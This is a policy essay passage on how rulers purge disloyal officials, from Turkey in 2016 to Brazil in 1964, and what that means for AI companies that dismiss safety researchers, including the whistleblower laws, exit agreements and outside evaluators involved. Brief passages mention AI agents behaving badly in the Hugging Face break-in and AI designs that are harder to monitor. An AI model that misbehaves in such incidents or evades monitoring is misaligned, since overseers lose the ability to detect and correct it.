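On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Aircraft bombed the parliament, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States, who denied any involvement. The army estimated that about 8,650 of its personnel had taken part.

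The removals went far beyond those people. The body that supervises Turkey's courts suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors the day after the coup attempt. The government expelled 149 generals and admirals before the end of July, and on 1 September it dismissed about 50,000 public employees, many of them teachers, in a single decree. By the end of the state of emergency in July 2018, it had dismissed about 125,000 people from public service by emergency decree. Most found their names in a list attached to a decree, with no individual explanation. Dismissed employees were also barred from public employment for life, and most lost their passports.

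The government could dismiss anyone it judged to have a connection with a terrorist organisation or another group it considered a threat to national security. The signs it relied on included belonging to certain trade unions, using the messaging app ByLock, sending children to schools run by the Gülen movement and having an account at Bank Asya, which had links to the movement. Nearly all of this was legal at the time. In December 2017 prosecutors announced that 11,480 phone users had wrongly come under suspicion because other apps had redirected them to ByLock's servers without their knowledge.

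Three days after the coup attempt, the European Union's enlargement commissioner, Johannes Hahn, said the lists of names seemed to have been prepared in advance. The lists may well have been prepared early, but that does not show bad faith. The government had regarded Gülen's followers in the police and courts as a threat since late 2013, when prosecutors opened a corruption investigation into people close to Erdoğan, and any security service would have kept files on these followers.

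The dismissal of academics is better evidence that the purge reached ordinary dissenters. In January 2016, six months before the coup attempt, more than a thousand academics signed a petition against military operations in Kurdish areas. The government later dismissed about 400 of the signatories by emergency decree. Their offence was publicly criticising a policy, and few people would have suspected them of helping a religious movement stage a military coup.

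At first, dismissed employees had almost nowhere to appeal. The Constitutional Court ruled in October 2016 that it could not review emergency decrees. In January 2017 the government created a commission of seven members, five of them chosen by the prime minister and other ministers. It began accepting applications that July, judged cases on paper without hearings, and issued its first decisions in December. By January 2023 it had decided 127,292 cases, nearly all about dismissals, and had ruled for the applicant in 17,960 of them, or 14%. People it turned down could challenge its decision in designated administrative courts in Ankara.

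That 14% is a poor estimate of how many dismissals were mistaken, because the commission was not independent of the government that had made them and accepted much of the same evidence. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the rights of a dismissed teacher, Yüksel Yalçınkaya, by convicting him of belonging to a terrorist organisation mainly because he had used ByLock. The court had about 8,500 similar applications pending.

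The timing fits Koga's findings, since Erdoğan acted after the coup had failed, when thousands of civilians had protested against it in the streets and few officers would have dared to try again. But he also had a better reason to purge than ever before. Any government whose own pilots had just bombed parliament would have removed many officers, so this one case cannot show how much of the purge was self-defence and how much was opportunity. For those purged, as with revoked clearances, winning an appeal could take years.

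### Goulart's trusted generals

João Goulart, who became president of Brazil in 1961, was not a dictator, but Brazilian presidents had long had to worry about the army. He tried to protect himself by promoting officers his government considered loyal, passing over others and sending unwanted ones to remote garrisons. By March 1964, several likely plotters had posts without troops, and generals who seemed loyal held the most important commands. Goulart's chief military aide assured him that he could depend on these commanders.

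On 31 March troops in the state of Minas Gerais rebelled. General Amaury Kruel, who commanded the army in São Paulo, was a personal friend of Goulart and his former war minister, yet he joined the coup once it looked likely to succeed. So did the commander in the north-east, and both men had already been in contact with the plotters. The current war minister was in hospital. In Porto Alegre a loyal general took over the regional command and offered to fight, but most of the divisions under him were joining the rebellion. Goulart declined and left the country.

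President Goulart's supporters had concentrated on generals, while the plotters recruited the colonels, majors and captains below them. A general who wanted to defend the government could do little if his battalion commanders refused to act. The government had also placed its most reliable officers in Rio de Janeiro, leaving less reliable ones for other regions. Kruel's signature on a 1954 manifesto against Goulart had been a warning sign.

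Goulart may have helped create the conspiracy against him by favouring loyal officers. Most of the generals who took part had been passed over for promotion, and he kept replacing war ministers who disagreed with him, which left him poorly informed about the mood in the army. But the economy was also in trouble, and many politicians, business leaders and the US government wanted him gone, so better appointments might not have saved him.

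### What carries over to a company

Employees of an AI company have no weapons, so findings that depend on fear of a coup are the least likely to apply to them. In Sudduth's account, a ruler postpones a purge because his officers might arrest him. A chief executive who dismisses ten engineers risks a lawsuit, bad publicity, resignations or trouble with the board, and may judge those risks acceptable at almost any time.

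Her argument could still apply where staff can threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. If so, purges should be more common when staff are temporarily less able to organise, for example when rival companies have stopped hiring or just after a protest has attracted little support. The findings on fellow plotters suggest that chief executives might also purge employees who organised colleagues to save them, because those employees could do so again, perhaps against them. Nobody has tested either idea on companies, so a board could treat dismissals in these circumstances as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof of a purge.

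Dismissal is also less frightening for engineers, who can leave for a rival, than for military officers, who seldom have another army to join. Company leaders have less to fear from dismissing an engineer, who loses access to the company's systems the same day, than a ruler has from dismissing a general who may still have allies in command of troops.

Companies cannot imprison or kill anyone, so their purges more closely resemble the mild ones in Montagnes and Wolton's model, in which people who disagree do not find it worthwhile to pretend to agree all the time. Employees with a lot to lose, such as a visa or unvested shares, may behave more like officials facing a harsh purge.

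The law slows company purges in some ways. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, but they may not punish employees for joining together over working conditions, and larger employers usually have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In Turkey, dismissals by list took effect overnight. A company can come close to that speed by cutting off employees' access on the first day and paying them for the full 60.

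The research on reshuffles probably applies best to companies, because its findings depend less on violence. Baturo and Olar draw on business studies that found that firms relying on the threat of dismissal did worse than those relying on rewards, and that fear makes employees keep problems to themselves. A chief executive who moves a critic to a comparable job elsewhere in the company avoids much of that fear while still removing the critic from the work in question.

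Nearly all of these studies measure whether a ruler stayed in power or whom he removed, and none measures whether staff became more willing to carry out an order they objected to. A cabinet that has stopped plotting may still delay, leak or do poor work, and a chief executive may be secure in the job while engineers refuse to release a model.

Some purges are also better recorded than others. Sudduth left out ten countries, including North Korea, Afghanistan and East Germany, because she could not find enough information about them. Newspapers are more likely to report the dismissal of an army chief than the early retirement of forty majors. Historians know a great deal about Stalin's purges largely because the Soviet Union collapsed and its archives opened. The quietest removals, which may also be the most successful, are the least likely to appear in any dataset. Companies publish less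 about their staff than many governments do, and employees who leave may have signed agreements not to explain why.

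## Dismissals, closed teams and exit agreements at AI companies

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Both sides have explained themselves publicly, which makes this the best-documented recent case of an AI company removing people it said it no longer trusted. It remains unclear whether the researchers lost that trust by mishandling secrets or by working too closely with outsiders.

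Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. METR examined the incident with another nonprofit, Redwood Research, at OpenAI's invitation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing", which "Pacing the Frontier" popularised.

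### What OpenAI and the researchers say

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

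The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information for a September article about AI designs that are harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation. Balesni said he was told he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and had kept his managers informed.

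Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

On 9 October OpenAI said its investigation had found breaches of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not publish the details.

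Another explanation emerged later that month. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

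Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people who care about security use them routinely. But they destroy the record that could have cleared the researchers, and a company that expects regulators to ask for its records has good reason to forbid disappearing messages. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena at about the time of the dismissals.

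On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

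### What would decide between the accounts

Wang's case should be the easiest to settle. An investigator could check IT records to see whether she had asked for her access to be removed before she opened the message, and email logs to see whether she opened one sensitive message or many. For Korbak, an investigator would need the written rules that applied in August and any instructions his managers gave him about METR. METR and Redwood may also have kept records of what he told them. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, who could confirm or deny it.

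Those records would show whether the three broke a rule, but not whether OpenAI would have dismissed other people for the same thing. An investigator would have to find out how the company treated colleagues who used Signal with outside researchers or opened the wrong email, and how the inquiry began. If OpenAI was looking for the source of the September article and checked everyone who had the relevant information, that would be an ordinary leak inquiry. The researchers' account would be more plausible if the company started with the people who talked to METR. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI found real breaches that it would have overlooked in someone it liked better.

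OpenAI may be unable to publish this evidence without revealing secrets or private messages. But it could show the evidence to a reviewer who does not report to the executives who made the decision.

The researchers also say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has tested this with a survey, and people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. But fear is likely even if OpenAI is right, because staff who don't know what is allowed will avoid anything that might be forbidden. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would reduce the fear without requiring OpenAI to admit a mistake.

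### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment, a team of about 20 people that studied how to control AI systems more capable than humans. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman in November 2023.

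Aschenbrenner later said that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop Chinese espionage, and that he sent it to the board after a serious security incident. By his account, the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said the main official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a different document, a set of ideas about safety, with outside researchers six months before. But he said the company told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the security memo. OpenAI later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

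He said that in interviews before his dismissal, the company questioned him about his team's "loyalty" and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman (thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*). If his account is accurate, those questions are a clear sign of loyalty screening, because they have little to do with whether he leaked a document. One dismissed employee's account is not enough to support the blogger's conclusion that OpenAI treated anything short of blind loyalty as a threat.

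Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led Superalignment together, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI argued that spreading safety researchers across the company would help them do their work. It can, but researchers on different teams have no shared manager to take up their objections and may not know how many colleagues agree with them.

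A few days after those resignations, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights that they had already earned. They could also be excluded from the occasional sales that let employees turn this equity into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, risking nearly $2 million in equity, about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the threat to take back equity and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company.

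Exit agreements of this kind also affect the staff who remain. A resignation encourages other doubters only if they learn why the person resigned. If ten people leave over the same safety problem and all sign the agreement, their colleagues may assume they left for better jobs.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling your employees" who wanted to inform regulators (Grassley 2024).

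### Protests and other disputes

On 16 April 2024, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, according to the protest's organisers, about 50 in total within a week. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only been standing nearby. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in disruptive activity.

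The speed of the dismissals is more troubling than the dismissals themselves. Few employers would tolerate people occupying an executive's office, whatever the cause, but a company can hardly examine 28 people's conduct carefully in a day. The dismissals may also have made colleagues who shared the protesters' views feel that it was dangerous to object in quieter ways.

Microsoft dismissed two engineers in April 2025 for interrupting its anniversary event to protest its work for Israel. It dismissed four more employees that August after further protests, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. A month later, it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Smith credited the newspaper, though the dismissed employees may also have helped draw attention to the issue.

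Confidentiality rules can also restrict mild criticism. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at Elon Musk's xAI, said the company had told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post ranked xAI's unreleased Grok 3 model below some OpenAI models. He resigned. He said xAI considered the post confidential because it mentioned Grok 3, though Musk had already discussed the model publicly.

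In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Outsiders cannot rule out the company's explanation either.

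### How the ways of removing people differ

Dismissal is one of several ways a company can lose its critics. The table compares five of them, based on these cases and on how US employment law generally works.

| Route | What outsiders see | Legal risk for the company | Likely effect on staff who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for misconduct | A named person and a stated reason | Highest, because a court can test the reason | Fear, or anger if they doubt the reason |
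| Reorganisation | A closed team and a business explanation | Low if people keep their pay and rank | Objectors lose colleagues and a manager who would back them |
| Layoffs | A number of jobs | Moderate, because of notice rules and records of selection | General insecurity |
| Buyouts | An offer to a whole department | Low, because people choose to leave | Little fear, but fewer doubters |
| Resignation of discouraged staff | Often nothing | Very low | Depends on whether they learn the reason |

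A reorganisation can involve a single person. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who ran its work on catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee said he was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Mądry kept a senior job, so there was no dismissal to challenge.

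Layoffs can hide a few targeted removals among hundreds of ordinary ones. When Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, outsiders had no way to check whether managers had targeted any critics, and there is no evidence that they did. Under US law, if an employer offers severance in a group layoff and wants workers aged 40 or over to give up age discrimination claims, it must list the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it kept. The list would not show who had criticised the leadership, but staff could compare it with what they know about their colleagues.

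Buyouts let employees with doubts identify themselves. In June 2025 the head of Google's search division suggested that its buyout offer might suit people who did not feel aligned with the strategy. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase was more open about this aim in 2020, when it offered severance to anyone unhappy with its new ban on political activism at work. About 60 people, or 5% of the staff, accepted. A buyout is fairer than a loyalty test because nobody has to leave and those who do are paid. It may also be more accurate, since employees know their own views better than any examiner. However, it also attracts people who simply have good job offers elsewhere.

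Resignations do the least damage to a company when the people who leave stay silent. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his warnings alarmed members of Congress within days (Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Leaders who want to avoid this have a reason to offer generous exit terms in return for silence.

### Why a run of departures does not show a plan

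Some clusters of departures happen by chance. Suppose a company has 100 teams of ten, and each employee has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. If employees decide independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one team will lose half or more of its members that year, and the press will report it if that team is the safety team.

In 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI at OpenAI had left within months. This is unlikely to be chance. If each person independently had a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a group of 30 would lose that many less than once in a thousand years. But they could have left for the same reason without anyone pushing them out. Kokotajlo said that they had given up individually, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close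 to building AI it was not ready to handle, and he described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks (Fortune (2024)).

Departures can also cluster across companies. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left or announced that they were leaving, for varying reasons (Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026)). The three rival companies are unlikely to have coordinated these departures. Documents that discuss removing critics would be better evidence of a plan, as would critics losing their jobs much more often than similar colleagues. A company that did not plan the departures can still be responsible for what follows if it leaves the posts empty or fills them with people who never object.

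### What the law protects

Most private employment in the United States is "at will", which means a company can dismiss an employee without a reason. An employee who challenges a dismissal therefore usually has to show that the company had an unlawful motive, such as racial discrimination or retaliation for reporting a crime.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. If the employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, courts presume retaliation unless the employer offers a legitimate reason. Many dangerous decisions about AI are legal, however, so the law may not protect staff who object to them.

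SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect on 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

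However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A contractor would not qualify, and an engineer who happens to notice that someone has removed a safety check may not either.

Neither law normally protects people who go to journalists or private organisations. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety groups, and thought there probably should not be one (Nolan). A spy could easily abuse a right to send secrets to any group that calls itself a safety organisation. The three OpenAI researchers would therefore have a stronger claim if they could show that the company punished them for internal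 warnings.

In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security weaknesses or serious dangers to public safety. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take those protections away. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging lawmakers to strengthen the proposals.

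The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further in some respects. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and in some cases protects people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. If an employer takes action that harms someone who has made a report, it has to prove that it acted for a different reason. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered violations of the EU's AI Act. It offers little help to people who work in San Francisco for a company based there.

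### Dismissed before saying anything

These laws mostly protect people for something they have done, so leaders can avoid the laws by removing likely objectors before giving an order. The table shows this for a safety researcher in California.

| What the researcher had done | Likely protection from dismissal |
|---|---|
| Told the attorney general or a manager about a catastrophic risk | SB 53 |
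| Told an agency or a manager about illegal conduct | General whistleblower law |
| Refused an illegal order | General whistleblower law |
| Told a journalist or an outside safety group | Usually none |
| Nothing yet, but the company feared a report of illegal conduct | General whistleblower law, if the researcher can prove the fear |
| Nothing yet, but the company expected a refusal of a legal order | Usually none |

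The fifth case exists because California's general law forbids employers from retaliating against someone they believe "may disclose" illegal conduct. SB 53 has no such wording. Even under the general law, a researcher who has reported nothing cannot benefit from the 90-day presumption and must find an email or a witness to show what the leaders were thinking.

In the last case, the employee may have no unlawful act to prove. Suppose leaders intend to skip a safety test that no law requires. They dismiss a researcher who has often defended the test, and tell her that her team is changing direction. She has not reported a danger, because the test is still running, and she has not refused to skip it, because nobody has asked her to. In an at-will system, her employer may dismiss her even if it admits that the reason is her defense of the test.

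The federal ban on punishing staff for joining together over working conditions offers a little more protection, because the National Labor Relations Board has applied it to an employee who had not yet spoken to colleagues. But the law excludes supervisors, and it may not cover staff who raise a danger to the public, since that is not necessarily a working condition.

Extending whistleblower laws would not easily fix this, because almost anyone who was dismissed could claim that they would have objected to something one day. Requiring a good reason for every dismissal would work better. In France, for example, an employer needs a "real and serious" reason to dismiss a permanent employee, and the employee can challenge the dismissal in court without having reported anything. Such a requirement would also make it slower and more expensive to dismiss people who do poor work. A company could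 voluntarily adopt a narrower rule that requires its board to approve the dismissal of anyone who can block a release on safety grounds.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can report a danger without risking a job at the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal records for six days. Their report gave the public a better idea of how large the attack was and how badly the AI agents had behaved. But METR called the investigation brief, and Rep. Greg Casar said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal also questioned OpenAI's reported steps to limit independent accountability (Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*).

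On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already said it would let outsiders such as METR check its safety practices. If the companies keep these promises, evaluators could notice that a team has stopped running a test even when everyone who would have complained has gone.

Outside evaluators still need help from staff. An evaluator with access to thousands of documents may not know which one matters, and a contact inside the company can explain what a log means or mention a system missing from the list. Korbak did that kind of work for METR. If his successor is afraid to say more than the rules clearly allow, METR could have the same formal access and learn less. The researchers also feared OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to restrict METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

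Selection can also affect evaluators, because a company that chooses them, pays them or can end their access at any time may prefer those who cause the least trouble. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have had nothing useful to add, but an organisation that depends on a company's permission also has a reason to avoid arguing with it in public. Evaluators would be more independent if someone outside the company appointed them for a fixed term and the company could not stop them from publishing their conclusions, though it would need a chance to remove real secrets first.

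Lawmakers could also treat approved evaluators like a regulator and bar companies from punishing staff who report a danger to them. Only organisations that had passed security checks would qualify, which would avoid the problem Bullock raised with protecting disclosures to any private group. An employee could then warn someone outside the company without deciding alone what was safe to reveal.

Evaluators still cannot substitute for staff who refuse orders. If an engineer refuses to disable a safety test, the leaders have to find someone else to do it. An evaluator can only report that the test was disabled, unless a law or contract gives the evaluator power to stop the release. A report may bring in a regulator or persuade the board to act, but it could arrive after the model is in use.

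## What a loyal workforce costs in competence

If an AI company gets rid of people who might refuse an order, it also loses the work they would have done. How much it loses depends partly on how good their replacements are. The loyalty-competence trade-off is the claim that leaders who choose subordinates for loyalty get less able ones.

Screening for loyalty is likely to lower competence even if loyal people are as able as everyone else. Suppose a company ranks 100 candidates by ability and wants to hire ten, but half of the 100 would refuse a disputed order. To find ten who would obey, it has to go down to about twentieth place on its list. The loss is larger if ability makes people less loyal, as several theorists think it does.

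### Why an able adviser can be dangerous

Egorov and Sonin (2011) argued in *Dictators and their Viziers* that an able adviser is a risk to a ruler because he can tell which plots will succeed, and therefore when he would gain from betrayal. Weak rulers in particular prefer a mediocre adviser.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) sets out a newer version of the adviser's decision. A ruler doesn't know whether he is vulnerable to a challenger and needs burdensome precautions to stay in power, so he appoints an adviser to find out. The adviser sees signs of either danger or safety, and the signs are right with probability θ, which measures his competence. The challenger offers him a reward R for hiding any danger from the ruler. If the adviser hides it, he collects the reward if the ruler falls, but the ruler punishes him if the ruler survives. An honest adviser receives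 his salary.

Let q be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, w the salary and π the harm the punishment would do. An adviser who has seen signs of danger hides them if the reward is greater than:

R* = w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

The table compares two advisers to a ruler who is vulnerable one year in five. The salary is 1, the punishment is 4, and the rewards on offer average 6 and follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are more common than large ones.

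| | Able adviser (right 95% of the time) | Mediocre adviser (right 80% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| How sure he is of the danger after seeing signs of it | 83% | 50% |
| Reward above which he betrays the ruler | 2.1 | 6 |
| Chance that he hides signs of danger | 71% | 37% |
| Ruler's chance of losing power that year | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| Chance that the ruler pays for precautions | 7% | 20% |

The mediocre adviser is easier to keep loyal because he doubts his own judgment. Even when he sees signs of danger, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the ruler will survive and punish him. He also raises more false alarms, so the ruler takes precautions more often. With these numbers, the ruler prefers the mediocre adviser once losing power is about three times as bad as taking precautions. If it is more than about eight times as bad, the ruler does better taking precautions every year and ignoring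 both advisers.

Harsher punishment can't solve the problem completely. If an adviser is never wrong, θ is 1 and the punishment drops out of the formula. He will betray the ruler for anything above his salary, because he knows the ruler is about to fall and won't be able to punish him. A weak ruler has the same problem with all his advisers. If he is vulnerable two years in five instead of one, the mediocre adviser betrays him for a reward of 2.9 instead of 6.

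A simpler calculation, which is not part of either model, also illustrates how a leader's choice can flip. Suppose a subordinate's value to the leader is their competence multiplied by their chance of staying loyal. An able candidate with a competence of 0.9 and a 70% chance of staying loyal is worth 0.63. A loyal candidate with a competence of 0.6 and a 95% chance is worth 0.57, so the leader picks the able one. If the leader comes to believe that the able candidate has only a 60% chance of staying loyal, their value falls to 0.54 and the leader picks the loyal one.

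The leader can also switch to the loyal candidate because betrayal becomes more damaging, even if it is no more likely. If the leader would lose 0.5 from a betrayal, the able candidate is worth 0.63 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.48, and the loyal one is worth 0.57 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.545.

In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called the original work a "toy model", which shows roughly how something works but is often useless for precise forecasts.

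Some of the same reasoning applies to an engineer who refuses to disable a safety test, even though that engineer isn't plotting with a challenger. A very good engineer is more likely to notice that a small change to the release process would disable the test, and to know whether refusing would block the change. A weaker one might make the change without realising what it does.

### People with somewhere else to go

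Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also concludes that less competent subordinates are more loyal, but for a different reason. Abler officials have better outside options, such as a job under the next ruler, so they have less reason to work hard at keeping the present one in power. In the model, rulers who care more about economic results hire abler people and lose power sooner, and rulers who think further ahead hire incompetent people more often.

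Able people may also leave. In June 2011, senior members of Newt Gingrich's US presidential campaign resigned together, badly damaging his chances. *La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) uses this and similar cases to motivate a model of two teams competing for a single prize. A team member with an outside option worth ω stays only if the chance of winning times the prize W is at least ω.

A company racing a rival may do better to hire a less able person from the start if one departure at the wrong moment would lose the race. Suppose an engineer holds shares that will be worth $3 million if the company wins and nothing if it loses, and another employer offers $1 million. The engineer stays as long as the company has at least a one in three chance of winning. If bad news cuts that chance from 50% to 25%, the engineer leaves, while a less able colleague with no other offer stays.

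Paying the engineer more would help, but Dessein and Garicano find that it doesn't solve the problem. To keep able people when there is bad news, the leader has to pay them more than their best alternative is worth, and may decide that they are too expensive. They apply this to both start-ups and political campaigns. They also suggest that believers in a cause are less likely to leave when things go badly, so a leader with a strong ideology can attract people who are both able and loyal. An AI company whose staff believe in its mission has the same advantage, as long as the leaders' orders fit that mission.

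### How repression leads to worse advice

In Egorov and Sonin's newer model, which covers many years, a ruler who defeats a challenger can kill him or let him live. Killing him may bring a period without challengers, but it also gives the ruler a reputation for being dangerous, so whoever defeats him later will kill him in turn. Losing power is therefore much worse for him than for a ruler who spared his opponents.

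The ruler in the table switched to the mediocre adviser when losing power became about three times as bad as taking precautions. Losing might be only twice as bad if he expected a quiet retirement, so he would keep the able adviser, but it might be five times as bad if he expected execution, and he would then choose the mediocre one. Repression makes him safer for a while, but it makes losing power worse for him, which gives him a reason to surround himself with people who won't recognise a disastrous plan.

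Egorov and Sonin apply this to Vladimir Putin, who gave as many as seven former bodyguards senior government posts and ignored experts who advised against invading Ukraine. They call much of the evidence on that decision anecdotal. Their theory also fits a case they mention that seems to contradict it. Francisco Franco brought in capable economic reformers about two decades into his rule of Spain, when repression had already fallen sharply. They also discuss the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, which shows that elected leaders can badly underestimate the cost of a war too.

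A chief executive who loses power faces nothing as severe as execution. But one who has unlawfully dismissed critics may fear that a successor will examine the records, and so may want deputies who would never help a successor take over. Nobody has tested whether this happens in companies.

A leader who wants good advice from people he distrusts can ask several of them. In Egorov and Sonin's model, when the ruler has two advisers, neither can be sure that the other will also betray him, so each needs a larger reward to risk doing so. The ruler can then appoint more competent people.

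Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, previews a model in which the danger to a ruler comes from the deputy himself. An incompetent ruler may appoint no deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, because he doubts he would win a fight for power. Most rulers choose someone neither too able nor too inept. Only a very capable ruler, such as Kemal Atatürk in Turkey, can risk appointing a very capable deputy, if he is lucky enough to find one.

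### Why some rulers keep able people

Other theorists think these models exaggerate the appeal of mediocre subordinates. Shih, Zhang and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, model a ruler whose government will collapse if nobody competent deals with a serious crisis. The ruler always prefers an able lieutenant, provided he can purge him later. He removes a weak one as soon as the weakness becomes clear. But each crisis the able lieutenant solves brings him more allies and more control over the state. Eventually the ruler may purge the lieutenant, or the lieutenant may overthrow the ruler. The two can also coexist for a long time if each has skills the other needs.

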